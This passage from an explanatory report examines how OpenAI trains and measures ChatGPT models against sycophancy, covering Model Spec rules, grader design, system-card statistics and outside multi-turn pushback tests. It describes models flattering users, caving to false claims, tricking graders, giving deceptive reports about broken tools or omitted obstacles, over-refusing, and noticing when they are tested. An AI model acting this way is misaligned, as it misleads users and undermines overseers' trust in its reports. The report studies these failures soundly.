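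Court cases or state investigations may reveal more about the update. On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A year earlier, Georgetown Law had asked who authorized the April update, what score a model needed for release and how OpenAI had tested its fixes. OpenAI doesn't answer any of these questions in its two accounts of the update.

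## How ChatGPT is trained to correct and disagree

OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is in the Model Spec, so that document is the best public description of what the company is training ChatGPT to do. In February 2025, two months before the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that the chatbot should be a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that doles out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

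The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) treats factual and subjective questions differently. On a factual question, the facts in the answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question or which answer they favor. ChatGPT may ask why the user holds a view, or sympathize, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree. On a subjective question, it should explain its assumptions and reasoning, and give constructive criticism when someone asks for feedback on their work. If a user objects to an answer, ChatGPT should change it only when the objection is well supported.

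A year later, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. ChatGPT should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style.

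*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage from the new Model Spec on how far ChatGPT should go in second-guessing people. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't foresee, where they need it most, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. ChatGPT should therefore bring up information and consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the choice to the user. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

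### Three kinds of disagreement

The right pushback depends on what the user has got wrong, if anything. Suppose a user has the flu and plans to take leftover antibiotics to kill the bacteria causing it. Viruses cause flu, and antibiotics don't work on them. A good reply explains this first, then suggests what can help, such as rest, fluids and, for people at higher risk, a prompt call to a doctor about antiviral drugs.

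The user might object that antibiotics cured their last flu in five days. ChatGPT should hold its position, because most people recover from the flu in about that time without them. If the user adds that a doctor has since diagnosed bacterial pneumonia, a known complication, ChatGPT should change its answer, because the diagnosis is good evidence for taking antibiotics.

A questionable plan may contain no error to correct. OpenAI's example in the new Spec is an angry email that the user might regret sending. If someone asks ChatGPT to sharpen a furious resignation letter, a good reply includes the sharper letter, mentions that they may need a reference from this manager, and offers a calmer version. Praising their courage would give them no new information, and refusing to write the letter would make the decision for them.

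Contested questions of values have no single correct answer for ChatGPT to defend. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI asked it to describe the significant views fairly, give them attention in proportion to their support and evidence, and generally avoid giving a verdict on ethical questions. OpenAI made an exception for violations of basic human rights, such as slavery. If a user writes that only a cruel person could oppose assisted dying, a good reply would give the case for letting people end unbearable suffering and the worry that ill or disabled people could feel pressure to die. A user who called the supporters murderers should get the same arguments. If either user claimed that no country allows assisted dying, ChatGPT should correct them, since that is a matter of fact.

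These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

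### How a sycophancy score changes the model

The GPT-5 system card has only a few sentences about training against sycophancy. They imply that the model writes one or more replies to a realistic conversation, a grader scores each reply for sycophancy, and OpenAI combines that score with its other reward signals before updating the model.

An invented example shows the effect the extra score can have. The model writes three replies to the user with the flu. A reward model that favors friendly answers gives each reply a quality score, and a grader adds a sycophancy score, which counts against the reply.

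| Reply | Quality | Sycophancy | Reward (quality minus sycophancy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the antibiotics | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Explains the mistake kindly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lectures the user on their ignorance | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

One common training method compares each reply's score with the average for the same prompt, then makes replies above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If replies are scored only on quality, the average is 0.67, so training would discourage both the approval and the lecture. Including the sycophancy score lowers the average to 0.33, so training would discourage the approval far more strongly but start to encourage the lecture.

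This may correct itself. As the kind explanation becomes more common, the average rises toward 0.8 and the lecture is below average again. But if the model rarely produces the kind explanation, it could spend a long time learning to lecture. The lecture has the best sycophancy score of the three, so some other part of the reward has to penalize overcorrection.

OpenAI hasn't published its grader's definition of sycophancy, the weight of the score or the number of conversations. It also hasn't said whether the grader could tell when the user was right, or whether training penalized needless disagreement. It's unclear whether the same grader produced the sycophancy results in the system card. If it did, some of GPT-5's improvement on the test may only mean that the model had learned to produce answers this grader scores well.

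*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, notes a similar gap in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The company blamed how it had weighted feedback signals but disclosed little more about how it evaluated behavior.

### What an OpenAI grader looks like

OpenAI has since published a similar grader, though for testing. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Each conversation comes with a short note on what would count as following the rule. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation, the reply and the note, then gives a score from 1 to 7 with a reason. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

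A sycophancy grader could work similarly. For the flu conversation, the note might require the reply to say that antibiotics don't treat the flu and to avoid scolding the user. A written standard like this makes it harder for a reply to score high on warmth alone. Guo and Wolfe also checked their notes against example replies that people had labeled as passing or failing, and reviewed the disagreements by hand.

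In these tests, GPT-4o followed the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. But the tests averaged fewer than three conversations per point, so they provide very little evidence about any single rule, including the one on sycophancy. The prompts are also simple everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up.

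Automated graders make mistakes, as do the people who check them. For GPT-5's factual accuracy tests, OpenAI compared a language model's judgments with those of human reviewers and found that they agreed 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. This is more reassuring for factual claims, which a grader with web access can look up, than for the resignation letter, where no source can settle how strong a warning should be.

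### Training and instructions

OpenAI can also use the system prompt to tell ChatGPT to be direct, as it did after the GPT-4o update. The company can edit the prompt within hours and undo the edit if it goes wrong, but this doesn't remove the tendency to flatter that the model learned in training.

OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to modify but affect replies less than post-training does. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also affects products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Those companies write their own system prompts, so their products get the model's trained habits but not the sentence OpenAI added for ChatGPT.

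Models also differ in how reliably they obey such instructions. OpenAI tests whether a model follows its system message when a user tries to get around it, for example by asking for a secret or a forbidden phrase. It reported that gpt-5-main had got worse on these tests and promised a fix. The tests don't involve sycophancy, but prompts are a less reliable way to control flattery if the model is less obedient.

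### The updates of 2026

A year after GPT-5, OpenAI again listed pushback among a model's improvements. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 6, 2026) announced a version for everyday chats that "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful." Plus and Pro subscribers got this version, while free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI did not make the same claim about Luna.

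In the post's one example conversation, a user in San Francisco asks whether they can cycle from the Mission to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older GPT-5.5 Instant replies that they will probably stay dry, then adds details about wind, temperature, sea mist, a cotton shirt and rip currents. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicts that they will stay dry, identifies the headwind as the bigger problem and suggests a light wind layer. When the user adds that they will leave at 5:30, it updates its advice without repeating the forecast.

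OpenAI prefers the second answer because it is focused, and most readers would probably agree. But the user hadn't made a mistake and both models told them much the same thing, so the example has nothing to do with correcting people. A better example would have had the user insist that their ride would be dry when the forecast was for heavy rain.

According to the post, on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. This should make Sol's corrections more accurate. The figures don't show how often Sol corrects a user who is wrong, because a model that can produce the right answer may still accept a user's false one, as the assistants in Anthropic's 2023 tests did with the misattributed poems.

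OpenAI has published more about honesty in GPT-6 than about disagreement. *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* says OpenAI trained both models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, and brought over Astra's advances in factuality and alignment. The page has headings for factuality, collaboration style and alignment, but none for sycophancy. Collaboration style could include how a model raises objections, but it could equally mean tone or how often the model asks questions.

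OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes more specific alignment tests for the chat models of October 7, 2026, with sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users, including when a search tool is broken. A model that hides a failed search may be telling the user what they want to hear, so these tests overlap with sycophancy. They don't cover the ordinary case in which the chatbot has done its work properly and the user is mistaken.

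OpenAI released these models three weeks before the new Model Spec. It may have trained them on drafts of the Spec, but the published text describes the company's current aims better than it describes how the company trained GPT-6.

### Learning to please the grader

Training against sycophancy stops rewarding the model for flattering users, but the model can still earn a reward by pleasing a grader who dislikes flattery. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn to cheat or "trick" fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

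A careless grader might reward replies that seem independent but don't help the user. For example, a reply could open with "I have to push back on that", raise a trivial point and then endorse the whole plan. The model could also criticize good and bad essays equally.

A model can also learn to disagree too much if users are wrong in most of its training conversations. For example, a developer might collect conversations in which the user is wrong 90% of the time, because these are the most likely to draw out sycophancy. A model that always disagrees would be right in 90% of them without checking any facts, but if users in ordinary conversations are right 80% of the time, it would be wrong in 80% of those. The developer can prevent this by including plenty of users who are right and marking needless disagreement as a failure. OpenAI says it used conversations representative of real traffic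 to train GPT-5, which should reduce this risk.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, suggests that the broader danger is real. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it chose. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded.

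The experiment didn't test sycophancy, and ChatGPT's models do receive safety training. But the experiment distinguishes between two reasons for correcting users that normally produce the same behavior. A model that has learned to care about accuracy should keep correcting users whatever it believes about the grader. If it corrects them because graders like corrections, it might go back to agreeing when it expects agreement to score well, and a test that resembles the training wouldn't reveal this.

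### Whether the training carries over

People use ChatGPT in far more situations than any set of training conversations can cover. A model trained to correct medical errors might still praise a bad business plan, or give in after an hour of argument if it was trained only on short exchanges.

OpenAI's work on a related problem has had uneven benefits. Earlier reasoning models would invent an answer when a search tool failed or describe an image that the user had forgotten to attach. To train gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI created tasks with similar obstacles and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The table compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3.

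| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies about impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model recognizes (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training, deception fell by roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that have no good answer, for example because they rest on a false assumption. The model still missed 47% of these, compared with 56% for o3. The smaller improvement is what one would expect if the training worked mainly on familiar situations, though the tests measure different things and the two models differ in other ways. AbstentionBench is also the closest of the four tests to correcting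 a user, since a false assumption in a question is easy to accept without comment.

Explaining the reasons behind good behavior may help. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

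This suggests that a model may learn less about pushback from a thousand examples of correcting flu myths than from a smaller number of varied conversations with good reasoning about when to disagree. It also gives OpenAI a reason for its plan to have models internalize the Model Spec. However, Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples because several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples don't show a model or a reader what to do when honesty conflicts with respect for the user's choice.

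### Other remedies

Researchers have tried changing each part of the training process. An early method used synthetic data, which is training text generated by a program. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues at Google took claims known to be true or false and paired them with invented users who held random opinions about them. Since the opinions had no connection to the truth, a model could only do well by ignoring them. After a short round of training on this data, the models followed users' opinions less often on questions they hadn't seen. The researchers left out claims that the model couldn't identify as true or false on its own, because it would have had no better basis for an answer than the user's opinion.

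Blank and colleagues almost stopped a chatbot from giving in by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. But the swap also trained the chatbot to prefer the answers of a much less capable model, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

Another approach changes the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who worked out when approval training amplifies agreement, also derived the smallest penalty that stops the trained model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. In the earlier savings example, this means subtracting the congratulation's whole reward advantage of 0.405, which would keep its share at exactly 20%.

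This does not reduce the sycophancy the starting model already had, which comparisons between training stages suggest can be considerable. A larger penalty would reduce that too. With β = 0.1, a penalty of about 0.56 would cut the rate of congratulation to 5%. But the developer has to penalize only undeserved agreement, so a grader must still work out whether the user is right.

A third group of methods works on the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues compared this activity in sycophantic and ordinary replies from two small open models. The average difference gives a direction that corresponds to sycophancy. Subtracting this direction while the model was answering reduced sycophancy, but it could also lower the model's scores on a general knowledge test. Adding the direction during training and removing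 it before using the model worked better. Because the added direction already made the model more sycophantic, training shifted the weights less toward sycophancy. This limited the increase in sycophancy from flawed training data and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

These methods could also make a model more stubborn. In earlier experiments, switching off the internal connections behind sycophantic replies made two small models less willing to accept valid corrections. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for optimism. It identified separate directions in models' internal activations for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user, and showed that each could be strengthened or weakened without much effect on the others. The two results are compatible because it is easier for a model to agree with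 a true claim it already accepts than to accept a correction to its own mistake.

If flattery and giving in on facts are separate inside the model, training can reduce one without reducing the other. A single sycophancy score, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, could then improve because the chatbot flattered users less, even if it still backed down when they insisted on a false claim.

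## How OpenAI measures excessive agreement

OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5 in two ways. The offline scores describe how the models behave when a message invites flattery. The production figures, which come from random samples of ChatGPT's replies, describe how much rarer sycophancy became in ordinary use, but OpenAI did not report how common it was before.

### The offline scores

GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. OpenAI described gpt-5-main, which scored 64% lower than GPT-4o, as "nearly 3x better".

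Every model answered the same messages, so easier questions can't explain the improvement, but the choice of messages might explain some of it. If OpenAI looked for messages that GPT-4o had answered badly, GPT-4o was bound to score poorly, and another model would have looked better even if it flattered people just as often overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of this effect. Two older models did badly on a set of prompts for getting around safety training, which OpenAI had expected because the prompts came from attempts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI doesn't explain in any detail how it picked the sycophancy messages.

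It also doesn't give the number of messages, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. If the scores are shares of replies, the gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level with about 80 messages. The gap between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking is much smaller and would require about 2,300. The improvement over GPT-4o is therefore probably real, but the ranking of the two GPT-5 models could be due to chance.

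The scores may be averages rather than the percentage of replies that were sycophantic. The October 2026 articles presented them as percentages, but OpenAI printed decimals under the heading "Result" and didn't define them. During training, the company scored replies by their level of sycophancy, which suggests a scale rather than a yes-or-no verdict. If the test used a similar scale from 0 to 1, then 0.052 is the average level of sycophancy across replies.

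Suppose two models each write 1,000 replies. The first writes 52 that are pure flattery and score 1, and the second writes 520 that are slightly flattering and score 0.1. If all the other replies score 0, both models average 0.052. "Under 6%" would fairly describe the first model, but more than half of the second model's replies contain some flattery. In the same system card, OpenAI specifies that its deception results are percentages of replies classified as deceptive, but it gives no such explanation for sycophancy.

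### The fall in real use

The production figures measure what OpenAI calls prevalence, the share of sampled replies that were sycophantic. That share was 69% lower with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% lower among paying users. We can't calculate how much sycophancy was left without knowing GPT-4o's share. The table shows three possibilities.

| GPT-4o's rate | Rate after a 69% fall | Rate after a 75% fall |
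|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 2% | 0.62% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

If 2% of replies to free users were sycophantic before the change, the number in every 10,000 would have fallen from 200 to 62. If the starting rate were 10%, free users would still get 310 after the change, more than the 200 they would have received before it in the 2% case.

Paying users may still have ended up with more flattery than free users, even though their rate fell by a larger percentage. If GPT-4o had flattered free users in 1% of replies and paying users in 2%, the new rates would be 0.31% and 0.50%.

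OpenAI gives no sample size here either, and sample size matters more when the behavior is rare. Suppose the company had checked 1,000 replies from each model and found 20 sycophantic ones from GPT-4o and 6 from gpt-5-main. That would be a 70% fall, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. With 100,000 replies from each model and the same 2% rate for GPT-4o, the interval around a 69% fall would be roughly 66% to 72%. OpenAI would need a sample of about that size to show that the difference between free and paying users was more than noise.

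The unnamed grader is another source of uncertainty. It may well have been a language model, since OpenAI used language models to grade other tests in the same card and its mental-health tests of October 2025. Even a good grader can be inaccurate when the behavior is rare. If a grader caught 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a 69% fall in the true rate, from 2% to 0.62%, would appear as a 44% fall, from 2.8% to 1.6%. Most of the replies flagged after the change would be false alarms.

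In that case the real improvement would be larger than the measured one. But a model trained to avoid obvious praise might flatter people more subtly, and if the grader missed this, the measured improvement would be too large. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors, though it still considers them useful for showing the direction of a change.

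Live tests are also harder to interpret because users react to the model's replies. In the offline evaluation, OpenAI could give both models identical messages. In a live test, someone whose business plan is criticized may argue, rephrase the question or close the window. Random assignment makes the two groups of users similar at the start, but their conversations soon differ, so some of the fall in sycophancy could come from people asking the new model for praise less often.

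Still, the two results support each other. If OpenAI had only taught gpt-5-main to handle messages like those in the offline evaluation, sycophancy should have fallen less in real use than in that evaluation. It fell slightly more, by 69% and 75% in real use compared with 64% in the evaluation. This is the best evidence in the card that the training worked outside the evaluation, as long as the two measurements didn't share a grader that missed the same kinds of sycophancy in both.

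### From one reply to a long conversation

Even if sycophantic replies are rare, a long conversation can have a substantial chance of containing one. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being sycophantic, a conversation with 50 replies would contain 2.5 such replies on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. At a rate of 0.62% per reply, that chance would be 27%.

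This calculation assumes that every reply has the same chance of being sycophantic and that one reply has no effect on the next. Neither assumption holds in real conversations. A chatbot has much more opportunity to flatter a user who wants an opinion on their first novel than one who wants to convert miles to kilometers. Its earlier replies are also part of the input for its next one, so if it has called a plan brilliant, it is likely to build on that praise.

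Sycophancy can therefore be concentrated in a few conversations. In an extreme case, all 50 replies are sycophantic in 5% of conversations, and none are in the other 95%. The rate per reply is still 5%, but only 5% of conversations contain any sycophancy, compared with 92% in the earlier calculation.

OpenAI sampled individual replies, so its figures don't distinguish occasional praise for a mediocre poem from hours of unbroken agreement with a mistaken belief, which could do much more harm. The risk of harm would be easier to judge from the share of conversations with several sycophantic replies, or the share of users who receive them week after week.

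The offline evaluation can't fill this gap, because its messages don't change in response to what the model writes. OpenAI's later tests with simulated users don't have this limitation, but they cover only mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The same method would work for simulating a user who keeps insisting on a false claim.

### A test for both kinds of mistake

A chatbot that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score on a test that only looked for undeserved agreement. OpenAI has had the same problem with refusals. On its hardest set of dangerous biology requests, the share of safe replies rose from 94.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% with GPT-6 Sol, but the share of harmless biology questions that the model didn't refuse fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. OpenAI also warned that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting misuse may come from a tendency to refuse requests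 in general.

The harmless questions revealed this drawback. OpenAI reported no equivalent for GPT-5's sycophancy score, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether gpt-5-main also began to dispute users' correct claims.

A paired test would catch both mistakes. The tester collects claims with a settled answer and first asks the model about each one neutrally, to check whether it knows the answer. The tester then writes two messages for each claim, matched in length, tone and confidence. For example, the user says in one message that antibiotics cure the flu and that they will take some, and in the other that antibiotics don't cure the flu and that they won't take any. A grader with the right answers records whether the model accepts what the user said.

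The invented results below show why both messages are necessary. The last column assumes that 90% of the claims users make in ordinary use are correct.

| Model | Accepts false claims | Disputes true claims | Mistakes per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 4% | 66 |
| New model A | 8% | 5% | 53 |
| New model B | 8% | 26% | 242 |

If the test included only mistaken users, both new models would get the same score, and the developer could report a 73% drop in sycophancy. But only Model A has improved. Model B has become more likely to reject any claim, true or false, and because most claims in ordinary use are true, it would make more than three times as many mistakes there as the old model.

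One way to measure how well a model tells true claims from false ones is to subtract the share of false claims it accepts from the share of true claims it accepts. The old model gets 96 − 30 = 66 points, model A gets 87, and model B gets 66. Model B is no better than the old one at telling true from false; it only rejects more claims, both true and false. A chatbot that always agrees gets 0 points, as does one that never agrees. The developer should still publish the two error rates separately, since a single number doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often.

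The neutral questions help show whether a user's opinion caused an error. If a model gives the wrong answer when nobody has offered an opinion, it may later agree with a mistaken user only because it lacks the relevant information. But if it answers correctly at first and changes its answer once a user disagrees, the user's message caused the change.

The same design works for users who object to an answer. In the test, the user objects to some correct answers and some wrong ones, and a good model changes only the wrong ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad followed the same principle in their test with both helpful and false suggestions.

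A reply that accepts a true claim is still inadequate if it is rude. A grader should also check for needless lecturing and pedantic corrections, especially when the user was right.

Social sycophancy is harder to test because there may be no right answer to compare the chatbot's reply with. For the user who has stopped speaking to their sister, the tester can also write the sister's account of the quarrel. A chatbot that tells each of them they were entirely right has flattered at least one. But this test only catches contradictions, so a chatbot that gives both siblings the same lukewarm reply would pass, even if one had treated the other terribly.

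A model may also recognize artificial messages as a test and behave differently, a problem that is growing as models improve. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can reduce the problem by basing both messages on real conversations, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

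### What later system cards report

OpenAI's later system cards are much longer in places than the one for GPT-5, but they mostly leave out sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has safety tests for subjects ranging from gender bias to accidental deletion of files, but none for sycophancy. The GPT-5.6 card from July has no section on it, and neither does the August card for the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. The GPT-6 Astra card covers health, factual errors and deception, with appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and OpenAI's personal agents. Its results on model behavior don't include a sycophancy score for any of them. The October 7 update on Sol and Luna includes a test called MentalHealthBench and has sections on model safety, health and factual errors, but none on sycophancy.

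It is less clear whether OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports a sycophancy score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through seven main findings from the card. None is about sycophancy, but a score could appear in the card's longer section on model behavior. A related finding among the seven is that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which makes the reports more pleasant but less honest.

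OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists separate addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna, so OpenAI may still report sycophancy elsewhere. But readers can't tell from the GPT-6 Astra card whether that model flatters people less than GPT-5 did.

OpenAI cautions that results from different system cards generally aren't comparable, because it keeps changing its graders, policies and test sets. To show progress on sycophancy since August 2025, it would have to run GPT-5 and a newer model on the same test.

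**The patient's opinion.** Two of the later cards include an experiment close to a sycophancy test. OpenAI gives a model a health question in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, and checks whether the suggestion changes the answer. It then asks a second model to work out from the first model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it replies) whether the patient's opinion influenced the answer.

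The published scores measure how well the second model did at detection, so they don't show how often the patient's opinion changed the answer. But OpenAI leaves out results when the added text has a detectable effect on fewer than 10% of the questions. Since it reports results for GPT-6 Astra, the opinion must have had a detectable effect on at least 10% of the questions at most of the reasoning settings tested. Astra's chain of thought often made its conclusion look independent even when the patient's opinion had shifted its answers. Its final replies, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

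A patient's own diagnosis can be useful evidence, so it isn't always a mistake for the model to be influenced by it. OpenAI evidently has data on how much a user's opinion changes GPT-6's answers. If it sorted the questions by whether the patient was right, it would have something close to a paired test.

**Rates in ordinary use.** The later cards also show how OpenAI could publish the starting rate that is missing for GPT-5. After a pilot with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used a method called deployment simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had an automatic grader label the result. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol replies would break its harassment policy.

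The company also tested which changes were statistically significant and how accurate the simulation was. When it simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic, the estimates for forbidden content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this was an increase from 0.05% to 0.07%, or only 2 more replies in 10,000. Readers can't convert the 69% fall in sycophancy into a number of replies in the same way.

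Deployment simulation works well for measuring sycophancy in that both models answer the same messages from ordinary use. But it replaces only the last reply. If GPT-5.5 had spent an hour praising someone's theory, GPT-5.6 Sol would take over a conversation already full of praise. The method can show whether the new model breaks the pattern in its reply, but not whether it would have let the pattern develop.

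## What outside tests find when users push back

Outside researchers have run several tests in which a simulated user keeps insisting on a false claim, but OpenAI hasn't published one. In other outside tests, the user asks a question based on a mistake or asks for advice about their own conduct.

### Arguing for 25 turns

In *SPINE* (September 2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues used three language models in each conversation. The first was the model being tested. The second played a user who was sure of a false belief, never conceded and made a new argument in every message. The third scored how firmly each reply held to the correct position, from 4 (firmest) to 0. A conversation ended after 25 turns or when a reply scored 0, which the researchers call a collapse. A reply counted as a collapse only if the model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, not if it conceded a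 point or dropped the subject.

Each model received 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. It still held firmly to this on the ninth turn but gave in on the twelfth. In its written reasoning, it wrote that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

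The table shows how often the four commercial models collapsed.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best in every column. By turn 25, its lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is small enough to be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and served as the judge, which could have biased its own result in either direction. The lead over the other two models is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra still ended up endorsing most of the false facts, and 40 of its 65 collapses came after the fifth turn, so a five-turn test would have missed them.

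Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't give them comparable training in defending a fact against a persistent user. OpenAI may be an exception, because it had used a sycophancy score in training since GPT-5. The stereotype figures leave out some bad replies. One model told a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, and said this wasn't prejudice. The judge recorded no collapse because the model hadn't stated the stereotype as a fact.

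The judge's mistakes matter more in long conversations because it scores each reply, up to 25 per conversation, and a single mistaken 0 ends the conversation. If it wrongly recorded a collapse in only 1% of replies, it would cut short 22% (1 − 0.99^25) of 25-turn conversations in which the model would otherwise have held out, compared with 5% of five-turn ones. The strict definition of a collapse should make such mistakes rare. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies, but the researchers don't report how many of the 12 disagreements were wrongly recorded collapses.

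### Why the models gave in

Earlier experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggested that models partly treat a user's claim as evidence. The long conversations suggest that this isn't the only reason models give in. The researchers could read the reasoning of three of the commercial models, but not that of GPT-5.6 Terra. When these three accepted a false claim, their reasoning still contained the correct fact 50% to 83% of the time, so in those cases they hadn't simply lost track of the answer.

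The simulated user could choose from 24 tactics, nearly all of them well-known fallacies. The judge lowered its score after 44% of messages that appealed to emotion, compared with 20% of those that used faulty logic and 22% of plain objections. Someone's frustration isn't evidence about how traffic lights work, so a model that was only weighing evidence shouldn't have found it more persuasive than an argument. However, the simulated user picked its own tactics, and if it appealed to emotion mainly when the model was already wavering, the figures would overstate the effect of emotion.

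It is also unclear whether reasoning at length makes a model more resistant. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in shorter conversations and found that reasoning models generally resisted better. Tang and colleagues compared two versions of the small open model OLMo 3 and found no such advantage. The reasoning version gave in on 88% of the false facts and 62% of the stereotypes, while the ordinary version gave in on 90% and 44%.

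Researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University, the SPINE team's institutions, also presented a study at EMNLP, a major conference on language AI. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that repeated objections could get chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. Tianyu Jiang, who worked on both projects, said the models refuse at first but give in after a few turns. According to the university, AI companies have made substantial changes since that study. TWiT.tv describes SPINE separately, as a preprint, so that remark may not apply to SPINE's results for GPT-5.6 Terra.

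### Climate facts under pressure

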